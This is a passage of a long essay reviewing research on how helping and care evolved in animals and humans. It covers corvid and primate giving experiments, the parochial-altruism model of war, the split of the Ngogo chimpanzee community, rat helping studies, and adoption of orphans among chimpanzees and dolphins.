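Researchers can test the link between way of life and helping outside primates by studying corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens, jays and magpies. About 40% of corvid species, spread across several branches of the family, breed cooperatively. In *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) adapted the group service test for 72 birds of eight species. When a bird landed on a perch, it tipped a seesaw that brought food within reach of its groupmates for as long as the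 bird stayed there.

| Species | Breeds cooperatively | Nests in colonies | Food delivered, by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Yes | 98%, 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | No | 57% |
| Jackdaw | No | Yes | 33% |
| Rook | No | Yes | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | No | 70%, 0% |
| Raven | No | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | No | 16% |
| Siberian jay | No | No | 0%, 0% |

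The three groups of cooperative breeders delivered 73% of the food on average, compared with 18% for the other eight groups. But those three groups belong to only two species. The figures for the other species are also hard to compare. Only three of the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus, so there were few birds to give or receive food. The researchers tested the Siberian jays in the wild, where the birds may have been less attentive.

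New Caledonian crows are the clearest exception. One group of three delivered 70% of the food, with a single juvenile responsible for nearly all of it, while a group of two delivered none. In the wild, young New Caledonian crows stay with their parents for up to two breeding seasons, but nobody has seen them help at a nest. If somebody does, these crows could become evidence for the hypothesis. For a fair test, researchers would have to settle how each species breeds before they know how generous it is.

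The main analysis counted how often 51 birds landed on the perch during the test. Females landed more often if their species bred cooperatively, and males landed more often if their species nested in colonies. The finding for males held no matter which species the researchers left out, but the finding for females held in only two of eight such checks. In the analysis of both sexes together, the averaged result was that cooperative breeding predicted landings, but this depended on jackdaws, which do not breed cooperatively. When the researchers left jackdaws out, a model with no predictors was among the best.

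Landing on the perch also counted even if no bird came to take the food, so a landing did not always mean that another bird was fed. Only 12 of the 51 birds landed significantly more in the test than in both controls. The two colonial species that do not breed cooperatively delivered no more food, on average, than the territorial ones. Males of colonial species may be more willing to give, or bolder around a strange perch.

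Horn and colleagues suggest that females in cooperative species give food to keep helpers in the group, since females usually do all the incubating and need the help. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and in the wild most helpers in these species are male.

The researchers also measured phylogenetic signal, which is how closely similarity between species follows their ancestry. The estimate was only 0.035, where 0 means that ancestry does not predict similarity. This fits the idea that generosity follows a species' way of life and can change quickly, although eight species are too few to confirm it.

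The magpies' behaviour itself is better established. In their earlier report on the same two groups, *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016) counted 97 deliveries in the last two test sessions. Another bird was already waiting at the food in only four of them, so the givers were seldom responding to a request. When the researchers later repeated the test, the two groups landed in 92% and 98% of trials with food, but in only 12% and 20% of trials without it.

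### Exceptions to the cooperative breeding hypothesis

Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, describe cooperativeness and shared care as tightly linked in both primates and birds. The corvid results are too fragile to support so strong a claim, at least for birds. Some cooperative breeders, including meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, have also failed other tests of giving. Some species that do not breed cooperatively, including long-tailed macaques and cichlid fish, have passed. Shared care of young therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for an animal to give food to others.

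The best-known critique, *Cognitive consequences of cooperative breeding?* (Thornton and McAuliffe, 2015), mainly addresses a bolder version of the hypothesis, in which cooperative breeding also makes animals more intelligent. Thornton and McAuliffe saw no reason to expect this and no clear evidence of it. According to *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2016), Burkart and van Schaik replied that the hypothesis might apply only to primates. The meerkats would then not count against it, but there would be very little to test it with, because the only cooperative breeders in the primate comparison were humans and a single family of monkeys.

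The critique does less damage to the claim about giving, but that claim raises a similar question. Helpers need to be willing to feed the young, but it is not obvious why that should lead them to feed adults. One answer is that helpers follow a rule of thumb, such as feeding anyone in the group. Burkart and colleagues note that unrelated animals that join such groups often behave just like the related helpers, and suggest that human generosity spread to non-relatives in a similar way.

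The hypothesis also explains only some kinds of help. Chimpanzees and bonobos comfort others in distress, and chimpanzees sometimes pass a tool to a partner that asks for it, although neither species breeds cooperatively. Perhaps shared care favours giving without being asked, while other pressures favour responding to somebody in trouble. This matters because responding to need is at least as much a part of kindness as handing out treats.

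### Depending on a partner

Michael Tomasello and colleagues proposed a different explanation of human helpfulness in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012). They argued that at some point human ancestors could no longer get enough food alone and had to forage together. Each then had a stake in its partners' survival, and so a reason to help them. In a second step, groups competed with each other, and people came to identify with their whole group.

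Suppose a hunter gets 100 meals in a season with a partner but only 60 alone. The partner is injured and has a 50% chance of recovering, which would rise to 90% if the hunter fed it 10 meals. Without feeding the partner, the hunter can expect

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 60 = 80 \text{ meals}$$

and by feeding it,

$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 60 - 10 = 86 \text{ meals}$$

Feeding the partner is not reciprocity, because the hunter gains overall from keeping the partner alive and well, even if the partner never returns the favour. But if another hunter could take the partner's place at once, the hunter would get 100 meals anyway and would lose 10 by helping. Interdependence therefore favours helping partners who are hard to replace, but gives no direct reason to help somebody who will never hunt again.

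Burkart and colleagues found that cooperative hunting did not predict giving in primates, but this was a weak test because only two of their nonhuman species, chimpanzees and capuchins, hunt together, and neither depends on hunting for most of its food. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reviews evidence against Tomasello's wider theory, including its claim that apes, unlike humans, would rather forage alone.

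Shared care of young is a form of interdependence, since a breeding female may lose her young without helpers. The two explanations differ over whether dependence has to involve raising young. Carnivores could provide a better test, because African wild dogs hunt together and feed each other's pups, while spotted hyenas often hunt together but mothers nurse only their own cubs. If wild dogs passed the group service test and hyenas failed it, that would suggest that joint hunting alone is not enough to produce helping.

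### Selection against aggression

Brian Hare, Richard Wrangham and others argue that some species became more helpful as a by-product of becoming less aggressive. They call this self-domestication, because it resembles how people domesticated dogs. In a Russian experiment, breeders selected foxes only for friendliness towards people, and the foxes' descendants also became better at following human gestures. If natural selection also favours gentler animals, they may become tolerant enough to help others.

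Bonobos are the main wild example of the self-domestication hypothesis because they seem less aggressive than chimpanzees. They are also a useful test case, since this hypothesis predicts that they will give readily, while the cooperative breeding hypothesis predicts that they will not because bonobo mothers raise their young largely by themselves.

In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) gave the group service test to 13 bonobos in a Belgian zoo. The bonobos pulled the handle in 29% of trials but usually let go before anyone could take the grape. They delivered food in 8 of 350 trials, and one adolescent and two juveniles made all eight deliveries. The chimpanzees in the earlier primate study had delivered about 12% of the food. In a choice test, the bonobos picked the option with food for a partner about as often when the partner could reach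 the food (53%) as when it could not (49%).

This result counts against self-domestication as an explanation of giving, although it comes from a single group. The grapes may also have made the bonobos compete, since two females took all of them in the trials where a bonobo could feed itself. Verspeek and colleagues suggest that adults may have disliked seeing others get food while they got none. A later group experiment found that chimpanzees can also be more generous.

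Other evidence on tolerance is mixed. More tolerant primate species gave more, but tolerance lost most of its predictive power once the researchers accounted for shared care. The colonial male corvids fit the hypothesis if nesting close together requires low aggression, but corvid groups that shared access to food more evenly did not give more. This may be because corvids often leave to hide their food, which gives others a turn however tolerant the group is. Wolves, which are not domesticated but raise their pups cooperatively, are also a difficulty for the hypothesis. In *Wolves more prosocial than pack dogs in a touchscreen task* (2019), Rachel Dale and colleagues found that wolves gave food to packmates, while dogs that also lived in packs did not.

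### Where shared care comes from

Shared care of young probably arises partly from monogamy, which keeps helpers closely related to the young they help to raise, as it does in insects. Charlie Cornwallis and colleagues compared 267 bird species in *Promiscuity and the evolutionary transition to complex societies* (2010) and found less promiscuity among cooperative breeders. Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock similarly reported in *Cooperative breeding and monogamy in mammalian societies* (2012) that cooperative breeding in mammals had evolved only in lineages whose members lived in pairs.

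Monogamy alone is not enough to produce helpers, however, because ravens and jackdaws form lasting pairs and raise their young without them. Climate may also matter. In a study of most of the world's birds, Walter Jetz and Dustin Rubenstein (2011) found more cooperative breeding where rainfall varies a lot from year to year. A pair that can raise young alone in a good year may need helpers in a bad one, which seems to be true of Kenya's superb starlings.

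Cooperative breeding in birds tended to evolve in milder places with reliable rain, and cooperative species then spread into harsher ones. *Cooperation facilitates the colonization of harsh environments* (Cornwallis and colleagues, 2017) found this order using the family tree of more than 4,000 species. Harsh conditions therefore do not seem to be what usually starts cooperation, though they might help to maintain it once it exists.

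Hardship can also change how animals treat each other within their own lifetimes. In 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the vegetation on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico with a large population of rhesus macaques, leaving them little shade from dangerous heat. In *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties* (2024), Camille Testard and colleagues reported that the macaques became less aggressive and more willing to sit near each other, and remained so for years. More tolerant macaques were also more likely to survive after the hurricane, but not before it.

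This change is striking because rhesus macaques are among the more despotic monkeys. But letting another macaque sit in the shade is not the same as helping it, and the macaque that tolerates its neighbours gets to use the shade too. The study shows that a group's tolerance can depend on its circumstances, which is a problem for comparisons that use one captive group to represent a whole species.

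### Do these patterns favour the narrow claim?

The comparisons fit the narrow claim better than the broad claim. Macaques, chimpanzees and ravens all have frequent contact with the same companions, at least in captivity, yet they delivered little food. Marmosets and azure-winged magpies are only distantly related, but both raise their young with helpers and both delivered a lot. Dependence on others to raise young is the best-supported predictor. Joint foraging has hardly been tested fairly, and reduced aggression may make helping easier without being enough to cause it.

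The contingency claim is harder to reject because it is about care rather than help. Magpies that deliver food unasked are better evidence of care than ants that respond to a chemical, but nobody has tested whether the magpies do more for a groupmate in greater need. Cooperative groups are mostly families, so even sincere concern within them might be care for relatives rather than kindness. To test for kindness, researchers could add an unrelated newcomer to a group of magpies or marmosets, make sure it could never operate the apparatus itself, and see whether the others still fed it.

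## Does care stop at the edge of the group?

Marmosets and azure-winged magpies readily feed members of their own group, but the group service test can't show whether they would feed a neighbouring group. Neighbouring groups often compete for food, territory and mates, so helping them could be a mistake. Some researchers think that humans evolved hostility to outsiders together with a willingness to help their own group even when it leaves them worse off. They call this combination parochial altruism.

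### How altruism and war could evolve together

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) presents the best-known model of parochial altruism. Altruists give something up to help their group, and individuals who are hostile to outsiders lose the chance to trade with them and may die fighting. Selection should therefore remove both traits, and Choi and Bowles began with the puzzle of why it hasn't.

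Choi and Bowles simulated a population of foragers, each either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. The foragers inherit the two traits separately.

| Type | Contributes to its own group | Trades with tolerant outsiders | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |
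| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |

Parochial non-altruists are hostile to outsiders but will not risk their lives for their group.

The population has 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation. In every generation, each group meets another. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the proportions of tolerant members in the two groups, the chance that the meeting turns hostile is

$$1 - T_1 T_2$$

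The probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the two groups' proportions of parochial altruists, so evenly matched groups rarely go to war.

Suppose 60% of group A are parochial altruists and 40% are tolerant non-altruists, and in group B the shares are reversed. The chance of a hostile meeting is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, and the chance that a hostile meeting leads to war is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the two groups go to war about 15% of the time. Group A wins 60% of these wars, and the rest end in a draw. Either way, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If A wins, half of B's survivors die as well, and the offspring of A's members take their places.

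If the groups meet peacefully, each tolerant member of A gains about 0.016 from trade and each parochial member gains nothing. Within each group, altruists then contribute 0.01 each towards something that benefits everyone, such as shared information. Each contribution produces a total benefit of 0.02, but the altruist gets back only a 1/26 share and so loses about 0.009. Members have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of the new generation moves to other groups.

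Within any group, tolerant non-altruists do best. A few altruists in a tolerant population lose out to members who take the benefits without contributing, and they gain nothing from war because there is hardly any. A few parochial non-altruists give up trade, and their hostility doesn't help their group because they won't fight. But when many individuals are both altruistic and parochial, their groups win wars and fill the losers' territory with their offspring.

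Most wars are between unequal groups, so when parochial altruists win, they usually replace groups with fewer of their own type. The benefits of their fighting therefore go mainly to other parochial altruists. Altruism spreads for a similar reason among bacteria that share iron. The fighters share in the victory, but their fighting is still altruism in the biologist's sense, because in the simulations each would have had more offspring on average if it had been tolerant or selfish instead.

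Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) describes simulations that began with only tolerant non-altruists and ran for 50,000 generations. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of the population were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

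Tolerant altruists, the type closest to kind, were uncommon in both states. In the peaceful populations, most individuals gave nothing, even to their own group. If the model is right, we should not expect generosity within groups to last without hostility between them.

### Objections to the model

Choi and Bowles acknowledge there is no evidence for the genes they imagined. They claim only that if people have an inherited tendency towards war, it could have evolved together with altruism. They also left out learning, although they accept that teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

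The model doesn't depend on an implausible amount of war, if the evidence about early societies is reliable. In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war in each generation, less than a third of the estimate that Choi and Bowles take from archaeology and studies of foraging peoples. But researchers disagree about how common war was before farming. The model does depend on most people staying in their group. Parochial altruists became rarer when the researchers increased migration or group size. Efferson and colleagues, whose model had more migration, found that competition between groups didn't reliably produce cooperation.

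A more basic problem is that tolerant altruists in the model never fight, even to defend their group. Many people would gladly trade with their neighbours but would fight if attacked. Such individuals could gain from trade and still make their group dangerous to invade, so they might do better than parochial altruists. We can't use the model to test this, because it assumes that only individuals hostile to outsiders fight.

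The model also treats group members as having similar interests in war. The review *Intergroup conflict* describes "impact individuals" in various species, who start or escalate fights and may gain more from them or run less risk than others. Some fighters may therefore be serving someone else's interests, and they need not be altruists to do so.

### Killing among chimpanzees

Chimpanzees defend territories and sometimes kill their neighbours. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, gathered records from 18 chimpanzee communities over five decades. They counted 152 killings, of which researchers saw 58, inferred 41 from strong evidence and suspected 53. Males made up 92% of the attackers. In 62 of the 99 observed or inferred cases, the victim came from another community, even though chimpanzees seldom meet outsiders.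 One community met outsiders on only 1.9% of the days researchers followed it.

Some anthropologists had blamed the killing on people feeding chimpanzees, cutting down their forests and crowding them together. Wilson and colleagues found that the number of males and population density predicted killings better than three measures of human disturbance did, and the data supported this explanation 6.8 times more strongly. The community with the highest rate of killing, Ngogo in Uganda, lived in a relatively undisturbed forest and had never received food from people, while the site that people had altered most had no killings. But when the researchers left out Ngogo, the number of males no longer clearly mattered. Critics writing in ProSocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained* also object that each community has its own history of poaching, crop raiding and lost habitat, which broad measures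 may miss.

Even if chimpanzees evolved to kill rivals, they may not be parochial altruists. In attacks on other communities where the numbers were known, attackers typically outnumbered defenders eight to one. An attacker with that advantage runs little risk and may gain territory, food or mates. If so, raiding benefits each attacker, whereas the fighters in Choi and Bowles's model would have done better by staying out of wars. To show that chimpanzees sacrifice themselves for their group, researchers would have to find that taking part leaves attackers with fewer offspring on average.

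### The Ngogo split

The Ngogo community of nearly 200 chimpanzees later split into two groups, one of which attacked the other, as Sandel, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*. For two decades, members of its Western and Central clusters had mixed freely, grooming each other and patrolling the border together. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* reports that five adult males and one adult female died in 2014, and a new male became dominant the following year. Some of the dead males may have kept the two clusters connected.

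On 24 June 2015, the two clusters approached each other near the middle of their territory. According to Down To Earth's *When bonds break*, the Western chimpanzees ran away instead of mingling, and the Central ones chased them. The clusters then avoided each other for six weeks. By 2018 they were separate groups, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group. Between 2018 and 2024, the Western group attacked 24 times, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) quotes Sandel as saying the conflict continues.

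Surprisingly, the smaller group attacked the larger one, with only 10 mature males against about 30. A small group can still raid successfully if it catches a few opponents alone, so the size of the raiding party may matter more than the size of the group.

The split is strong evidence against the idea that repeated interaction reliably leads to lasting concern for others. These chimpanzees knew each other well, and many had cooperated for years. However, an attacker may have groomed some members of the other group often and others hardly at all. The study's published data, *Data from: Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026), record which males groomed each other from 1998 to 2022 and could help researchers test whether attackers spared their former friends. If they did, individual attachments may have survived even though the groups had become enemies.

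In UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026), Sandel also suggests that broken relationships may matter more in human conflicts than religion, ethnicity or ideology, which chimpanzees lack. The split shows that a group can divide and fight without such differences, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant in humans, who often fight people they have never met. Sandel warns against calling the conflict a civil war. Genetic evidence also suggests that such splits are rare, with chimpanzee communities dividing permanently about once every 500 years. The only earlier report, from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, is disputed partly because researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees there.

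### Does conflict bring groups together?

If hostility to outsiders and care for one's group evolved together, the same mechanisms may support both. Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Oxytocin reactivity during intergroup conflict in wild chimpanzees* by measuring oxytocin in the urine of chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. Levels were higher just before and during conflicts with neighbours. According to the Max Planck Society's *Oxytocin enhances social affiliation in chimpanzee groups*, they were also high during hunts, but highest in conflicts. Neither the degree of danger nor friendly contact within the group explained the rise.

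The study followed only 20 chimpanzees, and it cannot show that oxytocin made them cooperate, since preparing to act together might itself release the hormone. The review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* suggests that oxytocin helps keep partners from letting each other down, and that this role probably grew out of the bond between mothers and their young. This would fit Preston's hypothesis that helping grew out of parental care. But mother rats also release more oxytocin when they defend their pups, so a mechanism that evolved for care may have been involved in aggression from early on.

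Conflict with other groups makes some animals kinder to their own group, but not all. *The dynamics of social cohesion in response to simulated intergroup conflict* compares earlier studies of many species. Green woodhoopoes (African birds) and samango monkeys became friendlier to groupmates around or after conflicts. Javan gibbons became less friendly, and bonnet macaques became more aggressive. Perhaps an outside threat unites animals that need each other to win, but mainly makes other species tense.

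Banded mongooses share the care of their young but fight neighbouring groups, sometimes fatally. These small African carnivores live in groups of about 20 adults, and males guard pups at the den and escort them as they learn to find food. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* gives estimates of 0.7 to 4.1 fights a month for each group. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* reports that these fights caused at least 10% of adult deaths and 20% of infant deaths where the cause was known. Shared care was the best predictor of giving within primate groups, but it evidently does not guarantee peace between groups.

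Rufus Johnstone and colleagues reported in 2020 that female banded mongooses start many of these fights. Females gain by mating with males of the other group during the battle, while their own group's males suffer most of the injuries and deaths. A male might still gain by fighting once a battle has begun, because he could lose more if his group were defeated. This differs sharply from Choi and Bowles's account, in which wars favour those who sacrifice themselves for their group. The mongoose findings suggest that frequent wars can evolve because those who start them don't suffer most of the harm.

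### How rats learn who belongs

In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal's team investigated how rats tell groupmates from outsiders, using the door-opening test from its earlier work on trapped rats. The free rats were all male Sprague-Dawleys, a white laboratory strain. The trapped rats were either Sprague-Dawleys or Long-Evans rats, which have black and white fur. The researchers counted a free rat as an opener if it opened the door on two consecutive days and on at least three days overall.

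| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with its own strain | Cagemate of its own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with its own strain | Stranger of its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with its own strain | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Lived with a Long-Evans rat | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had lived with a Long-Evans rat for about two weeks | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
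| Raised from birth by Long-Evans rats | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Raised from birth by Long-Evans rats | Stranger of its own strain | 1 of 8 |

Rats freed strangers of their own strain as readily as they freed cagemates, but most did nothing for strangers of the other strain. After living with a single Long-Evans rat for about two weeks, they freed Long-Evans strangers too, even though they had gone back to living with their own strain before the test. They must have learned something from one individual and applied it to others like it, but the researchers don't know whether they learned a smell, a sound or an appearance.

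The Sprague-Dawley rats raised by Long-Evans mothers are the most informative. If rats had an inborn preference for their own strain, or learned it from their own bodies, these rats should have helped other Sprague-Dawleys. Only one of eight did, and it had spent the longest with Sprague-Dawley pups. The fostered rats were more anxious than normally raised ones, but this cannot explain why they mostly helped one strain and not the other. But the groups were small, and the differences only just reached statistical significance.

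In nature, a rule based on familiarity would mostly favour kin, but it would also let a rat that joined a new colony come to treat the other members as its own group. But rats that met an unfamiliar strain for an hour a day over 12 days still did not start helping, so they may need to live with another rat, not just meet it. Age seems to matter too, as *In search of prosociality in rodents* describes work by Breton and colleagues in which adult rats favoured their own group but adolescents did not.

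The rats that opened the door may still have been seeking company, since the freed rat stayed in the arena with them. Rats that did not open the door fought more with the trapped rat once it was out. They may have cared less about unfamiliar rats or been afraid to let them out. Whatever the motive, the rats' group boundaries depended on which rats they had lived with.

### Tolerance without borders

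Bonobos are the best evidence that apes can get on well with their neighbours. Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in 92 years of combined observation of four bonobo communities. Neighbouring groups sometimes travel and feed together. In *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023), Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck reported that wild bonobos from different groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo groomed each other, shared food and supported each other in disputes. The partners were unrelated and often got no immediate return.

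Bonobos that cooperated more within their own group also tended to cooperate more with outsiders, especially cooperative ones. They resemble the tolerant altruists that stayed rare in Choi and Bowles's model, but the model's foragers could not choose generous partners in other groups, as these bonobos seem to do. Partner choice may let generosity across groups survive, as Robert Frank argued it can among people. But if bonobos choose partners who are likely to help them later, their cooperation may be reciprocity. Sharing food with outsiders too old or badly injured to repay them would be better evidence of kindness.

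Bonobos may also have less to gain from attacking. Wilson and colleagues suggest that their food supply lets them stay in larger parties, so attackers rarely find a bonobo alone. In the earlier zoo experiment, adult bonobos delivered no food to their groupmates, so animals that tolerate outsiders do not necessarily make a habit of giving.

Oxytocin doesn't seem to explain bonobos' tolerance of other groups. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*, a 2025 study, found that neither sex had higher oxytocin levels when another group was present. Bonobos may not experience these meetings as the kind of challenge that raises oxytocin in chimpanzees.

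Argentine ants tolerate far more outsiders than bonobos do, if we count every nest as a group. People have accidentally carried these ants around the world, and in many places the ants form supercolonies, in which workers and queens move freely between nests. In 2002, Tatiana Giraud, Jes Pedersen and Laurent Keller described a supercolony that stretched about 6,000 kilometres from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain. Ants from opposite ends accepted each other although they could never have met. But when the researchers put ants from this supercolony with ants from a second one in Spain, the two groups fought to the death.

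The ants recognise each other by chemicals on their bodies. A supercolony can be enormous because so many nests have similar chemicals. Its ants treat billions of strangers as nestmates but do not tolerate ants with a different scent. No ant needs to care about a distant nest for this to happen, so tolerance of many strangers is poor evidence of kindness.

### Can humans widen the circle?

Many scientists who study the evolution of morality think that humans have a tribal moral nature, because moral feelings evolved to help people cooperate within groups that competed with each other. On this view, people can learn to care about outsiders, but this goes against their nature, so any progress will be partial and easily lost.

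The philosopher Allen Buchanan rejects this view in The MIT Press Reader's *Our Moral Fate*, an interview about his book of the same name. He accepts that people will always tend to divide the world into "us" and "them". But he thinks human moral nature is flexible, with a capacity for both inclusion and tribalism, and that the social environment determines which one develops. Some species of water flea grow a protective helmet only if they detect predators while young, and we wouldn't call the helmeted form their true nature. Buchanan similarly thinks that signs of threat prompted early humans to react tribally, and that people can be more inclusive where such signs are absent.

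His main evidence is that moral concern has widened. Many societies have abolished chattel slavery, given women and minorities more equal rights, and passed laws against the worst treatment of animals. An exclusively tribal moral nature would not easily explain why people fought for the rights of strangers and even other species. The rat findings support a modest version of his point, since the rats' bias was strong but depended on their experience.

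A defender of the tribal view could reply that two centuries is a short time, and that the gains are incomplete and sometimes reversed. Buchanan can attribute each reversal to a worse environment, but then his theory might fit any outcome. To test it, researchers would have to predict which conditions should widen concern, then check whether the wider concern lasts as long as those conditions do. Changes in the law are also an imperfect measure of care, because a person can support equal rights out of fairness, or obey a law against cruelty to avoid a fine, without feeling much for those the law protects.

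The two views also differ on what to do about tribalism. If it is an instinct, people can only try to restrain it. Buchanan would instead change the conditions that bring it out. His suggestions include having more than two political parties, proportional representation, and requiring large majorities for important laws, all of which reward politicians for compromising with opponents. He thinks past progress was largely luck, because nobody designed societies with their moral effects in mind. He admits he doesn't know how people who are already deeply divided could cooperate enough to make these reforms.

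## Why do animals and early humans care for those who cannot repay?

Reciprocity can't explain help for those who will never return it, such as an orphaned infant, a groupmate with a permanent disability or an animal of another species. These cases come closest to kindness as defined here, but researchers mostly come across them by chance, so the evidence ranges from decades of systematic records to single stories.

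### A disabled infant at Mahale

*An observation of a severely disabled infant chimpanzee in the wild* (Matsumoto, Itoh and colleagues, 2016) describes a female born in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains with symptoms resembling Down syndrome. Healthy chimpanzees can sit up by six months, but she could not until her 20th month. The researchers never saw her walk or eat plants. Her feet were too weak to grip her mother's hair, so her mother, Christina, held her with one hand and walked on three limbs. Christina once gave up fishing for ants in a tree because she needed one arm to hang on and the other to hold the infant.

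The infant lived for 23 months. When the infant was 10–11 months old, researchers watched the family for 881 minutes, and her older sister looked after her for 124 of them. Christina sometimes handed the infant to the sister before feeding. The researchers did not see the sister help after she gave birth in November 2012, and the infant disappeared the next month. The sister's help may have kept the infant alive, but we can't tell from one case.

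Christina had let unrelated chimpanzees carry her earlier offspring but not this one, so we don't know whether they would have helped. Both carers were close relatives, which means their care doesn't count as kindness. Even mothers don't always care for their infants. Matsumoto and colleagues cite two disabled infants born in captivity. One mother neglected hers, and people raised it. The other neglected hers for ten days, then accepted it with human support.

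### Who adopts orphans?

The evidence on orphans is more systematic. Boesch, Bolé and colleagues (2010), in *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees*, drew on 27 years of records from three communities in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. They counted an adoption only if an adult stayed with an orphan for at least two months, waited for it on journeys, defended it and shared food with it. In 36 cases, a young chimpanzee lost its mother or carer and survived for more than two months, and in 18 of these an adult adopted it.

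Males carried out ten of these adoptions, although male chimpanzees normally do little to raise young. Only one was the orphan's father, and genetic tests showed that three others were unrelated to the orphans they adopted. One male, Porthos, carried an unrelated infant on his back for 17 months, even during encounters with neighbouring communities, until he died of anthrax. Another, Fredy, spent about two hours one day cracking 196 nuts and shared pieces of 79% of them with an unrelated orphan. But a middle-ranking male called Ulysse ended both of his adoptions when rivals harassed the orphans.

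*'Adoption' by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees* (Hobaiter, Schel and colleagues, 2014) combined the Taï records with those from three East African sites. Unrelated adults adopted the orphan in 20 of 36 cases, and older maternal siblings did so in 14. Siblings usually stepped in within days, while other adopters took five months on average. No unrelated chimpanzee adopted any of the 16 orphans that had an older maternal sibling in the group, even though most of those siblings were still immature.

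In the Sonso community of Uganda's Budongo Forest, a four-year-old orphaned chimpanzee went 11 months without consistent care before an unrelated female adopted her. Such a delay is hard to explain if adopters respond only to need, because an orphan needs help most urgently at the start. Hobaiter and colleagues think adoption depends on social bonds, which maternal siblings already have and other chimpanzees need time to form. Consistent with this, they found no adoptions by siblings that shared only a father, which do not grow up together. However, researchers often don't know who an orphan's father was.

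It is also unclear how much adoption helps. At Taï, adopted orphans were no more likely than other orphans to survive for two years, which Boesch and colleagues attribute to generally high mortality. In the Sonso community, all seven adopted orphans survived, compared with one of four that nobody adopted. But two of those four disappeared along with their mothers and may have died with them, which leaves only two for comparison.

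### Wounds, snares and violence

Injured chimpanzees occasionally get help from others too. *Self-directed and prosocial wound care, snare removal, and hygiene behaviors* (Freymann, Hobaiter and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 30 years of records from Budongo. It reports 34 cases in which a chimpanzee tended itself and seven in which one tended another, mostly by licking a wound or helping to remove a hunter's snare. Four of the seven involved non-kin. The proportions were similar at Ngogo. *Insect applications to open wounds by chimpanzees in the wild* (Kolff, Acosta Flórez and colleagues, 2025) reports five cases there in which a chimpanzee put insects on its own wound and one in which a chimpanzee put them on another's.

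Help seems to be rare compared with need, since about 40% of the known members of the Sonso chimpanzee community have had snare injuries. The records can't show how often injured chimpanzees get help, because they combine a logbook of noteworthy events with videos and researchers' anecdotes, and nobody counted the injured chimpanzees that others ignored. Most wounds heal, so many of those helped could repay the favour, unlike an infant.

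The same community can be brutal. During four months in 2021, Freymann and colleagues recorded two injuries around the time of infanticides, and several males badly beat an adult female. Mothers' attachment to their infants also varies. Some chimpanzee mothers carry and groom a dead infant for weeks, but *Maternal cannibalism in two populations of wild chimpanzees* describes mothers that ate their dead infants, so the most devoted mothers may not be typical.

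### Help across species

An animal that helps a member of another species is not helping kin, and in most cases it has no prospect of being repaid. In the best-known adoption of this kind, a bottlenose dolphin in French Polynesia adopted a calf that was probably a melon-headed whale while she was already raising a calf that was probably her own. *Cross-genus adoptions in delphinids* (Carzon, Delfour and colleagues, 2019) describes the case. The dolphin and her adopted calf stayed together for almost three years, and the other calf disappeared at about 18 months old, according to The Independent's *Dolphin adopts baby whale in ‘astonishing’ first known case*.

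The adoption may have harmed the dolphin's own calf, since National Geographic reports that the adopted calf repeatedly shoved it from its place beneath her. Carzon and colleagues call the behaviour non-adaptive. They suggest that the dolphin was an inexperienced first-time mother and that the calf got her to adopt it partly by persisting. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a 2025 review of peaceful contact between primate groups, lists only one other adoption across genera, of a marmoset by capuchin monkeys.

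Dolphins are not reliably gentle with other animals' young. *Agonistic interactions initiated by adult bottlenose dolphins on Antillean manatee calves* describes a dolphin that swam with a manatee calf for several minutes, with the calf in the position a young dolphin takes beside its mother. Minutes later, a dolphin rammed the calf out of the water and bit it repeatedly. Observers who saw only the two swimming together might have reported another adoption.

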